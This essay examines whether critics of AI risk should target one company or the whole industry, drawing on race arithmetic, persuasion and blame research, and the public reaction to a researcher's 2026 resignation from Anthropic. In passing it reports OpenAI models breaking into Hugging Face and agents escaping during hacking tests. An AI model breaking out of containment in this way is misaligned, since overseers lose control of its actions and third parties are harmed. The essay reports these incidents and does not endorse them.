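Even criticism of the whole industry can slow down only the most careful companies, as Scott Alexander feared. In a 2022 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, he imagined activists shaming AI companies the way environmentalists shame oil companies. He expected this to do the most damage to "the companies most capable of feeling shame", which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He asked whether it would be better for OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040 or for Facebook, which he thought cared less about safety, to reach it in 2044. He admitted that he had made up the dates and that a choice between 2030 and 2060 might be different, because thirty more years of research could transform alignment.

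The worked example shows how this could happen. Suppose that criticism persuades only A to slow down. A's own risk falls from 15% to 8%, but its chance of building the technology first falls from 30% to 10%. The total risk is then:

0.1 × 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.278, or 27.8%

Although A has become safer, the world has become more dangerous. But a small effect on the rivals can reverse this result. If the same criticism also lowered their risk from 30% to 27%, the total would be 25.1%, slightly lower than before the criticism.

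Pressure that slows every company equally avoids the problem, because no company loses ground to its rivals. But critics can criticise every company equally without putting equal pressure on them. Leaders who already worry about AI may take general criticism seriously while other leaders ignore it. Alexander mentioned that Mark Zuckerberg, head of what is now Meta, had called warnings about extinction "irresponsible".

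Critics also can't assume that careless companies will fall behind. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and that managers at Boeing knew about and played down flaws in the 737 MAX, whose crashes killed 346 people. Both companies are still very large. Critics would probably need the law, or at least customers and employees willing to leave, to put equal pressure on companies that care about safety and companies that don't. Alexander himself was willing to accept a rule that let only three big companies research superhuman AI, and only very slowly, although as "a sort-of-libertarian" he hated the idea.

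Grace thinks people who make this objection define the critics too narrowly. They tend to ask what the AI safety community should do, and that community has friends at the more careful companies but little influence elsewhere. Many other people have a stake, and some of them may be better placed to influence Meta or a developer in China. She also expects that broad condemnation of AI progress would affect which jobs researchers took and which laws governments passed, so it could slow a company even if its leaders were unmoved.

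Uneven pressure has this perverse effect only when it falls hardest on the safest company. Criticism that made the most reckless developer more careful would lower the total risk even if the other companies ignored it. But it is hard to know which companies are safe and which are reckless. Alexander counted OpenAI among the careful companies in 2022, and four years later its models were responsible for the most serious of the break-ins.

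### Who counts as everyone?

If no joint slowdown is possible, A's original argument still holds. A total risk of 25.5% is still lower than 30%, and a critic who agrees with A's numbers can't conclude that A should leave just because every company is doing something wrong. But A can stay in the race without going as fast as possible. Grace built a simple model in which one developer should put all its effort into safety even though its rival puts everything into speed, because the rival benefits from half of the first developer's safety work. The result depends on the numbers she chose, and she offers the model mainly as evidence that the answer isn't obvious.

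Pachocki gives another reason to continue, which would still hold if critics blamed the whole industry. He thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI. A slowdown among the leading companies would not remove that need if criminals, or developers who had not agreed to slow down, already had dangerous AI. But he also writes that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

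The "someone else" argument can also return between countries, when "everyone" leaves one out. In September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is the same case A made, applied to countries instead of companies. Amodei accepts much of it. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, that it was "absolutely correct" to say China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. He proposed using export controls to build a lead and then using part of that lead for safety, perhaps six months out of two years, though he said this might not work. Anthropic has likewise argued that democracies must lead in AI.

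Other people now use the argument against Anthropic. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump against Amodei, although the last step of Amodei's plan is to seek coordination with authoritarian governments too.

Whether a company that refuses to join ruins a slowdown depends on how far ahead it gets and how dangerous it is. Suppose one rival, which starts with a 20% chance of building the technology first, refuses to slow down. Its risk stays at 30%, while A and the remaining rivals cut theirs to 8% and 12%. If nobody's chance of being first changed, the total risk would be 14.4%. The refusing company's chance would probably rise, but it would have to go from 20% to about 77% before the partial slowdown did more harm than good.

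Someone who thinks a victory for the outsider would itself be a catastrophe will reach a different answer. If they count the risk from that victory as 100%, the slowdown starts to do harm once the outsider's chance of winning passes about 32%. So people who disagree about a partial slowdown may agree about the dangers of AI and disagree mainly about China.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he has demonstrated it. He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last and how a small advantage would turn into military domination. He also asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh everything else.

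Including China would answer Bessent's objection directly. Alexander told people who work on AI policy that an agreement with China sounded really hard to reach. They asked whether it was harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point. Grace adds that if fear of China is all that prevents the United States from restricting AI, China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries slow down. Countries have also reached similar limits without a treaty. Few places pursue genetic modification of human babies, even though it might give a country an advantage, and a scientist in China who tried it went to prison.

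## Are people more persuaded by criticism of a whole industry?

Industry-wide criticism may answer the "someone else" argument better but still persuade fewer people. No published experiment seems to have tested this by showing some people a criticism of one AI company and others the same criticism of all AI companies. The closest evidence comes from research on other subjects, including poverty, bank scandals and car recalls.

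The answer also depends on what "more weight" means. Industry-wide criticism might make people more likely to believe the problem is real, angrier at whoever caused it, or more willing to support regulation. It might also do more to change how companies behave. These outcomes don't always go together. For example, someone who learns that four AI companies had similar accidents may become more worried about AI but less angry with OpenAI.

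### Who gets the blame

In an influential theory from the 1960s, the psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that people explain someone's behaviour partly by considering whether others act the same way in the same situation. If one student fails an exam, people suspect that the student didn't work hard enough, but if the whole class fails, they suspect the exam or the teacher. By the same reasoning, a break-in by OpenAI's models looks like OpenAI's fault, while break-ins by four companies' models seem to result from something the companies have in common.

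Criticising the whole industry helps critics who want people to see competition as the problem, although a shared failure can have other causes. It also gives each company an excuse.

In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar studied how television news affects whom viewers blame. Viewers who saw thematic reports on poverty, which describe general conditions, tended to hold society responsible, for instance because of failed government programmes or a weak economy. Those who saw episodic reports, which show a particular case such as one poor family, were more inclined to blame the poor. *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues* (Iyengar, 1996) concluded that episodic news leads people to focus on what private actors do and to overlook political leaders. Coverage of a single break-in might therefore lead people to blame OpenAI, a private actor, while coverage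 of the whole industry might lead them to ask why the government allowed it.

These experiments are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. Ostfeld and Mutz (2014), in *Revisiting the Effects of Case Reports in the News*, point out that Iyengar used real news reports, so his episodic and thematic versions differed in many ways besides their framing. The results also varied widely between comparisons, and the evidence that blame then changes people's views on policy was mainly correlational. Springer and Harwood (2014), in *The Influence of Episodic and Thematic Frames on Policy and Group Attitudes*, add that the poverty findings were in the direction Iyengar expected but were not statistically significant.

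The people in Iyengar's poverty reports were also victims, whereas critics of an AI company accuse it of wrongdoing. Simmons's (2019) experiment on a police shooting is a closer comparison. One version of the story emphasised the officer's excellent record, and the other emphasised racial differences between the police department and the community. Simmons expected the second version to increase blame for both the officer and his superiors. The evidence for this was inconclusive, but participants' race and ideology significantly affected whom they blamed and how severely they wanted to punish them. Readers who already have strong opinions about Silicon Valley may be just as hard to persuade.

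Companies often blame outside causes for their decisions. Brutger and Guisinger (2021) studied explanations such as foreign competition and changing markets in a survey experiment about General Motors factory closures in the United States and Canada. They argue that such explanations change whom the public holds responsible, and therefore which policies people want. An AI company offers the same kind of explanation when it says that competition with China forces it to hurry.

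### Anger at a named wrongdoer

Naming a company probably makes people angrier than criticising the whole industry does. Small and Loewenstein (2005), in *The Devil You Know*, found that people punished identified wrongdoers more harshly than equivalent unidentified ones, even when the identification gave them no meaningful information about the wrongdoer. Participants' self-reported anger helped to explain the difference. Earlier research had found that people are more generous to an identified victim than to a statistical one, and Small and Loewenstein think both effects occur because people react more emotionally to a specific target.

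A vague complaint about "the AI industry" would therefore probably provoke less anger than a complaint about OpenAI. But critics of the whole industry can also name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and say what each did wrong. The experiment compared known wrongdoers with unknown ones, so it does not show whether people would be equally angry with all four companies or would divide their anger among them.

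Later research has also produced mixed results. *Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*, a plan for an experiment, lists several studies in which identifying the offender worked in the offender's favour. It proposes that the effect depends on whether the person choosing the punishment is a victim or a bystander. Most people who read about the Hugging Face break-in are bystanders.

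### Which critics people believe

A critic who attacks OpenAI and says nothing about Anthropic may look like a partisan of Anthropic, especially if the critic works there or owns its shares. Under Kelley's theory, listeners are less likely to think the facts led a speaker to a position if something else, such as the speaker's job, would also explain it. They are more likely to think so if the job would discourage the speaker from taking that position.

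In a 1966 experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, described in Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human*, a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken published a more detailed test in 1978, which Wood (1978) describes in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Participants read about a town whose main employer had to change how it disposed of waste. A quick change risked financial trouble for the company, while a gradual one risked permanently polluting the river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of protecting the river. Some participants learned that he used to be connected with industry, and others that he used to be connected with environmental groups. His audience also varied between the company's workers and a group of environmentalists and people whose businesses depended on tourism.

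The lawyer was more persuasive when his past or his audience made the speech surprising. Participants thought he was sincere but had a distorted view of the facts when the speech fitted his past, and insincere when it fitted what his audience wanted to hear.

People may suspect that an Anthropic employee who criticises only OpenAI has sincerely come to believe, after years at Anthropic, that Anthropic is the more careful company, or is saying what colleagues want to hear. Both explanations become less plausible if the employee also criticises Anthropic, as Jacob Coxon did.

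However, someone who criticises only their own employer is even more plainly arguing against their own interests. An OpenAI researcher who calls OpenAI reckless gets no benefit from the comparison with its rivals, while one who calls every company reckless spreads the blame. These experiments support criticism of one's own side, which can mean criticism of a single company. A critic with no connection to any AI company may not look partisan for naming just one, unless they keep choosing the same one.

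Criticism of the whole industry can lack credibility for a different reason, which is that few people have inside knowledge of several companies. A former OpenAI employee can describe what happened at OpenAI but may only be guessing about Google, so listeners could reasonably believe the claims about OpenAI and doubt the rest. Insiders at different companies can get round this by making the same criticism, as the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" did. They work at four rival companies, so no single employer's interests can easily explain why they agree, although they may share the industry's assumptions.

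Wood notes that researchers did not always find an advantage in arguing against one's interests. In a 1968 study, a speaker who said what people expected lost a little credibility but was still as persuasive as a speaker about whom they had no expectations. Wood also predicted that the advantage would disappear when a speaker took a position far from the audience's own. If so, someone who considers AI harmless might reject a warning about human extinction no matter who gave it.

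When the heads of AI companies warn the public about their own products, the warning is especially persuasive only if listeners believe it goes against the speaker's interests. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (June 2026) reported that only 9.1% of 1,690 American adults surveyed thought the rules AI companies propose were primarily designed to protect the public. When Amodei or Altman says that the whole industry needs rules, many people may therefore think he is trying to shape the rules in his favour.

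### Support for regulation

Criticism of one company can build support for rules that cover its whole industry. In 2010 the US Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act, its most comprehensive reform of finance since the Great Depression. *The Art of the Shitty Deal*, by the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee, shows that congressional hearings had turned one bank, Goldman Sachs, and its chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, into the face of the whole industry. According to Prospect's review of their book *Billionaire Backlash*, the 2008 financial crisis had not been enough by itself to produce strong regulation. Culpepper and Lee argue that scandals turn vague public opinion into outrage, which makes it embarrassing for politicians to side with lobbyists.

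This is only one case, and many things besides the hearings affected the law. But Culpepper and Lee have also run large experiments. In *Banklash*, they and Jung surveyed nationally representative samples in six countries, 27,673 people in total, and gave some of them news coverage of bank scandals to read. Several kinds of scandal story increased support for financial regulation. In an earlier summary of the research, Culpepper (2021) reported that the most consistent effect came from stories that connected a scandal to political capture, in which companies gain too much influence over the people who are supposed to regulate them.

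A project report on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results, adds that anger helped to explain the effect. This makes the choice harder for critics who want regulation. If they blame competition, people may be more likely to see the need for a general rule, as Iyengar's work suggests. But if people aren't angry with a particular company, they may not care enough to demand the rule. The success of stories about political capture suggests that critics might not have to choose, because those stories combined a scandal with an explanation of why the usual checks had failed.

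Shandler (2026) extended this research to technology companies with an experiment in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants first answered a separate survey, and the researchers later assigned them to read coverage of the 2018 scandal in which the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. The results supported the idea that a scandal at one company can create an opportunity for new regulation.

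The bank and Facebook experiments are good evidence that a scandal at a named company can lead people to support general rules, but they did not compare this with the effect of criticising the whole industry. A version of the Facebook story that also accused Google and Twitter might have produced more support or less.

Springer and Harwood compared an individual story with general information, though on a very different subject. They randomly assigned American students to read either an article about bees or one calling for the abolition of Social Security, the government's pension programme. Of the 197 students in the final analysis, 98 read about a retired man who wanted to abolish the programme and 53 read similar arguments supported by statistics. The students who read about the retired man were significantly more likely to agree with the article.

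Naming an individual may have worked here because the message was that people should rely less on the government, and a story about a self-reliant pensioner suits that message very well. One version featured a wealthy 73-year-old former chief executive, and it worked partly by persuading students that individuals should be responsible for their own retirement. A story about one AI company might likewise persuade people that the company should behave better, but do less to persuade them that the government should regulate it.

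Industry-wide criticism could also increase support for regulation by reducing trust in AI companies generally. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) cites research showing that people who trusted the fuel industry tended to oppose regulating it, while people who distrusted it tended to support limits on fossil fuels. The paper predicts the same pattern for AI. This gives some support to the idea that broad criticism would work, but trust and views on regulation may be related for other reasons, such as political ideology.

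### When one company's scandal hurts its rivals

The public may also extend criticism of one company to the whole industry, even if the critic doesn't. Marketing researchers have studied this spillover for years because it costs companies money. *When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?* (Roehm and Tybout, 2006) reports three experiments on when a scandal at one brand damages people's beliefs about its competitors and about that type of product in general.

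The American Marketing Association's *Brands May Suffer Impact from Rivals' Bad Press* (2017) describes a study of car recalls in which a 1% rise in concerns about a rival model led to a loss of $3.8 million a month in sales. The damage was most likely to spread when brands came from the same country or were dominant in the market. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all large American companies, so a scandal at one of them may well make people suspicious of the others. But car buyers can punish a manufacturer simply by buying a different car. People who dislike what OpenAI did might stop using AI altogether or just switch to Claude.

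Whether a scandal at one company affects people's views of others depends largely on what they think caused it. Victoria University of Wellington's *Report offers advice for avoiding 'crisis contagion'* gives the researcher Daniel Laufer's example of a soft drink that causes a crisis because it contains so much sugar. If people think soft drinks in general are high in sugar, they will blame other manufacturers too. Similarly, people will probably worry about Claude and Gemini if they think OpenAI's agents escaped because AI agents are hard to contain, but they may not if they think OpenAI was careless.

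When one company has a crisis, a rival that insists it is different can make the damage worse. If people already link the rival to the crisis, Laufer advises it to issue a denial and explain clearly why it was not involved. If the risk of spillover is low, he thinks it should stay silent, because an unnecessary denial could draw attention to it. Anthropic could hardly have stayed silent in July, when it had break-ins of its own to disclose. A company that had found no break-ins would have had to judge whether people already suspected it.

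These studies measure beliefs and sales, which give companies a reason to change, but do not show that companies do change. An AI company that loses customers because of a rival's scandal might improve its testing, or it might buy more advertising. Of the four outcomes, change in company behaviour has the least experimental support.

### Tests of messages about AI

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) is the closest thing to a test of this for AI. In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial to show how they feel as they listen to a message. Engagious held separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, in two rounds in late July and August.

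In the first round, the message cited warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They had regarded catastrophic risk as speculation but now took it seriously. Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect".

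A concrete incident at a single company therefore seems to have been more convincing than general warnings from the heads of several companies. But these were focus groups, and Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two messages. It also made other changes between the rounds. For example, the new script acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that it is dehumanising, which did much better. Any of these changes could have contributed to the result.

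The second script criticised frontier developers in general as well as OpenAI. It used the incident as an example, then argued for government regulation because developers across the industry were not taking safety seriously. Culpepper similarly found that the most consistent stories about bank scandals connected a scandal to a wider failure. Critics may do best to start with something one company did and then explain why it could happen elsewhere.

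In the first round of groups, participants supported all six policies that Engagious described, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Critics who want those rules may not first have to persuade people that AI could cause a catastrophe. However, conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, and some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them.

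Many Americans may not need much persuading that AI companies are at fault. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that people dislike AI companies so much that several complained its survey was biased in the industry's favour, despite an effort to word it neutrally. Most respondents supported penalising AI companies for harms. Someone who already feels this way learns less from another criticism of the industry than from hearing about a break-in they didn't know had happened.

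Randomised experiments about AI have tested other kinds of message. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages reduced support for regulation, so the way people describe AI can affect which policies others want. But the experiment did not vary who was to blame. The title of Amsalem and Zoizner's analysis of 138 experiments on political framing, *Real, but Limited*, suggests that any effect of changing who is blamed may also be modest.

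Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily. They could give everyone the same account of the Hugging Face break-in and randomly vary the next paragraph, so that it blamed OpenAI, blamed each of the four companies by name, or blamed competition between them. They could also vary whether the critic worked for OpenAI, a rival or neither, and then ask people how serious the problem was, how angry they felt and which rules they supported. The effect on the companies would be harder to study, because a short survey puts no pressure on OpenAI.

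## What does the reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation show?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives". Five days later the post had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the technology blogger paddo (2026). No earlier resignation over AI safety had drawn nearly as much attention, but this one case doesn't establish that critics do better when they accuse more than one company.

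### What Coxon accused each company of

Coxon criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints all seven of his posts. In the fourth, he wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first". Better leaders might fix the problem he saw at OpenAI, but they could not end a race by themselves.

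Coxon thought well of Anthropic in some ways. Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* reports that he moved there partly because of its reputation for taking safety more seriously. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he worried about what it would do later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also sensed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. He therefore criticises Anthropic for deciding to race, and gives no example of competition causing a safety lapse there.

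Coxon named only two companies, and his posts do not mention Google or Meta. But according to Calcalist, he had concluded that no company could currently be trusted to build AI that outperforms people at a broad range of tasks. His conclusion therefore applies to the whole industry, although he has inside knowledge of only two companies.

Coxon told Axios that he left after four months, two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This answers the common suspicion that warnings about extinction are advertisements for powerful products. He still has equity in OpenAI, so he has some interest in the success of Anthropic's main rival. But he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly, so the shares do not seem to have shaped his complaint.

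Coxon's short time at Anthropic is a better reason for caution. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes a reply from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon could reach such a definite conclusion after "six weeks on the job". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, suspects that false claims about Coxon's time there came from an inaccurate AI-generated profile (*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, 2026). Even four months isn't long, though, and Coxon knew OpenAI much better.

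### His answer to the "someone else" argument

Coxon writes that Anthropic is racing because its people believe that "no one else will act responsibly", which is the "someone else" argument. He rejects this reasoning, writing that trying to solve alignment at top speed "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available".

Coxon can accept that Anthropic is safer than its rivals and still argue that it has options besides racing or leaving. In the worked example, company A defends itself by comparing the 25.5% risk if it stays in the race with the 30% risk if it leaves. Coxon wants A to consider a joint slowdown too, which would lower the risk to 10.8%, and to give up on it only if the others would almost certainly refuse. His demand is reasonable if seeking an agreement does no harm, but too strict if the attempt would let a reckless rival get ahead.

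Coxon thought the Hugging Face break-in had made pacing agreements between American developers more viable. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, and said that doing so might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

He also objected to who makes the decision, writing that nobody should launch such a gamble "from a private company's Slack" (its internal chat). Even if Anthropic has estimated the risks correctly, it is exposing billions of people to a danger they have not agreed to. Anthropic can reply that its rivals will expose them to a greater danger, also without asking. That may justify the gamble, but the public still has not agreed to it.

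At the end of the thread, Coxon asked researchers whether they should carry on because "it's happening anyway". They can use the "someone else" argument about their own jobs, as Glover's weapons scientist did. They have more justification for it than Anthropic does, since a company can replace one engineer fairly easily. But Coxon asked them to call for different conditions, which they can do together and without resigning. Forlini (2026) complained in *Fortune* that Coxon had not said what people were supposed to do. That is a fair complaint about the general public, but Coxon did give his former colleagues something to do.

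### What his colleagues confirmed

Less than an hour and a half after Coxon's first post, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied, "Jacob is correct here". He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

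Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Joe Benton, also a safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". According to paddo, Amodei said in a CNN interview on 13 September, the day after he published his essay on pacing, that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed.

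Hubinger agreed with Coxon only that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. His reply, reproduced in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026), quotes the post where Coxon made that claim. Hubinger did not say that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, and his remark that it was trying its best suggests that he thought otherwise. His figure is a personal estimate, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out, and many serious researchers would give a much lower one.

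Anthropic's staff could agree with most of what Coxon said without calling their employer worse than its competitors. But when Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", so his colleagues could not support him publicly without criticising their own company's priorities. Insiders may therefore find it easier to confirm criticism of the whole industry than criticism of their own company.

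But a criticism that a company can agree with so easily may put little pressure on it. On the day of the CNN interview, paddo argued that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". Agreeing certainly required little of Amodei, but it was too soon that day to know what it would change.

### Comparing the audiences

Coxon's resignation is usually compared with those of Leike and Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research until he resigned in February 2026. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports over 100 million views for Coxon, 6.1 million for Leike and roughly 1 million for Sharma. Later counts for Coxon were higher.

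| Who and when | Main target | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | OpenAI | 6.1 million |
| Sharma, February 2026 | Several global crises, with some criticism of Anthropic | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Coxon, September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | 169 million in five days |
| Hubinger's reply, September 2026 | AI in general, and Anthropic's lack of a plan | 41 million in two days |

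These counts are not strictly comparable because Sharma's covers only the first 48 hours. His final total was probably higher, but even if it reached 15 million, Coxon's would still be about eleven times as large. Huamani reported that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but the true number was probably lower because X counts views, and one person can view a post more than once.

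A bigger problem is that Sharma made a different kind of complaint. The American Bazaar reported that he wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. He did say it was hard to let values govern actions at Anthropic. But he planned to become "invisible" and study poetry (Tech Brew, 2026), which gave politicians and journalists little to follow up.

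People also often compare Coxon with Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, and he put the chance of a catastrophe at 10–20%. He was far more eminent than Coxon and warned about the technology as a whole, but Lichtenberg judges that his departure had less effect. Hinton gave his warning in the *New York Times*, so there is no view count to compare with Coxon's.

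That leaves Leike as the only clear example of single-company criticism. He and Coxon resigned more than two years apart, and much else had changed in the meantime.

### Other reasons the post spread

Public opinion had turned against the AI industry, partly because of data centres, the buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run models. Data centres were not yet a political issue when Hinton resigned. Lichtenberg reports that three polling and tracking organisations dated the turn to February and March 2026, just as Sharma left. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about electricity prices. People who are angry about their bills may be readier to share a post that accuses AI companies of recklessness, even if they don't believe that AI could kill them.

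The summer's break-ins had also made the danger easier to imagine. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Nathan Lambert (2026) argues that earlier warnings had failed to catch on, but that the Hugging Face incident and AI's recent breakthroughs in mathematics had made people more receptive. This is plausible for people who follow AI, but less so for the general public, since most members of Engagious' focus groups that summer had not heard of the Hugging Face break-in.

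Several writers give Coxon's colleagues most of the credit for the attention his resignation received. Researchers had been resigning with similar warnings for years, and paddo thinks this one spread because serving staff confirmed it. The journalist Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, admits that Coxon's post made little impression on him at first because he had heard it all before. He describes Hubinger's reply as another jolt to the discussion. But Hubinger had also been giving similar warnings for years. In a 2022 talk he guessed that an AI which thought it could kill people would do so. His message was much the same in 2026, so something else must help explain why it reached a vastly larger audience. One difference is that he was now replying to a post that was already spreading.

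Coxon also had help from the press. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview with him 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three accounts that post about AI policy shared it within 15 minutes. Ben Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, calls this part of a well-orchestrated strategy. He says that Coxon had links with effective altruism, a movement that prioritises preventing disasters from AI, before he worked at either company, but he thinks Coxon's fears are heartfelt. Lambert instead calls it "opportunistic media coordination" and thinks nobody involved knew how widely the post would spread.

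Preparation of this kind probably helped Coxon at first, but it does not set him apart from the others. Hinton spoke to the *New York Times*, and Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI in February 2026, wrote in its opinion pages that she objected to advertising in ChatGPT.

### When attention feeds on itself

A post's popularity can spread it further. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, so more of them repeat it. In an information cascade, people set aside their own judgement and copy the crowd because they assume so many others must know something. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the response to Coxon a preference cascade, in which people admit to a view they already held privately once others do.

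How much the reaction is worth as evidence depends on the kind of cascade. In a preference cascade, each new person who speaks up reveals that they had the same worry all along, whereas later statements in an availability or information cascade add very little. Marks and Benton work on AI safety at Anthropic, so their statements count for more than another million views from strangers. Lichtenberg notes that a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's huge audience does not make him more credible than Hinton or Sharma.

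Cascades also make it hard to work backwards from the size of an audience to its cause. Suppose that a post first appears to 1,000 people and that each viewer brings in 0.9 new viewers on average. The total audience is then:

1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10,000

If 1,000 people see a post at first and each viewer brings in an average of 0.9 new viewers, the total is 10,000. If each brings in 0.99, only 10% more, the total is 100,000. So Coxon's post could have had 28 times as many views as Leike's without being close to 28 times as persuasive. A slightly angrier public or a slightly better phrase might have been enough to produce the difference.

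### Critics who did not believe the forecast

Several prominent critics took Coxon's charge seriously while rejecting his fears of extinction. Lambert considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he wants people to debate the risks of biological disasters and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. He thinks many people at AI companies, especially Anthropic, have lost touch with the outside world and overestimate how quickly AI can improve itself.

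Marcus agrees that extinction is very unlikely but thinks catastrophe is a real risk. He called for a boycott of generative AI after reading Hubinger's reply. When people ask what would happen if China carried on, he answers that it is time to make a deal with China.

The computer scientist Cal Newport was more shocked by the replies from Anthropic's staff than by the resignation. His *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* argues that the danger comes from one narrow type of system, agents that run unsupervised for days with hacking tools and few safeguards. He believes that the companies could stop developing these agents with almost no loss of revenue. If so, commercial pressure is a poor excuse for continuing. However, the summer's break-ins happened during tests of hacking ability, and a company that gave up such tests would know less about what its models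 could do.

Marcus and Newport can condemn the companies without accepting the companies' forecasts because recklessness depends partly on what a person believes. Someone who pulls the trigger of a gun they think is loaded has behaved badly even if the gun turns out to be empty. Hubinger's 10% estimate may be far too high, but it is still a reason to ask why a company carries on when its senior staff believe that figure.

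### What politicians did

Politicians responded within about two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

The most ambitious American proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, was to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. According to paddo, Sanders had been working on such a bill before Coxon resigned, so Coxon's post brought the proposal attention but did not prompt it.

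On 10 September *Axios* reported that Josh Hawley, another Republican senator, had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. Newton reports that Hawley called OpenAI's handling of it "reckless", although he also asked about incidents elsewhere. The proposals for a treaty and a ban covered every developer, but Hawley began his search for documents and answers with one company and one event, even though the whole industry was under attack that week.

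### Did it matter that he accused both companies?

Accusing the whole industry was not enough by itself to get this much attention. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was much better known than Coxon and had criticised every lab two days before Coxon's post. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July had also addressed the whole industry. Both warnings came after the public had turned against data centres, but neither drew as much attention.

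It is also unclear how many people saw Coxon's post as a criticism of two companies. Many headlines described an Anthropic researcher quitting, and Newport's headline named only Anthropic. Nolan observes that Anthropic had largely escaped this kind of public rebuke before, while OpenAI had received most of the criticism. Perhaps people paid attention because someone had finally accused the company with the best reputation for safety.

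The best argument for the two-company framing is that it made public agreement easier for Anthropic's staff, which helped the post to spread. But the post Hubinger endorsed named no company, so he might have endorsed it just as readily in a thread that criticised only Anthropic.

Coxon's case shows that critics can accuse more than one company and still attract enormous attention. Testing whether accusing several companies attracts more attention would require comparing similar insiders who resigned at about the same time, some accusing one company and others several. The next prominent resignation does not allow that comparison, because David Robinson, like Coxon, called for change across the industry. Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should operate like nuclear plants, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer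 quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

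## What is lost when no company is named?

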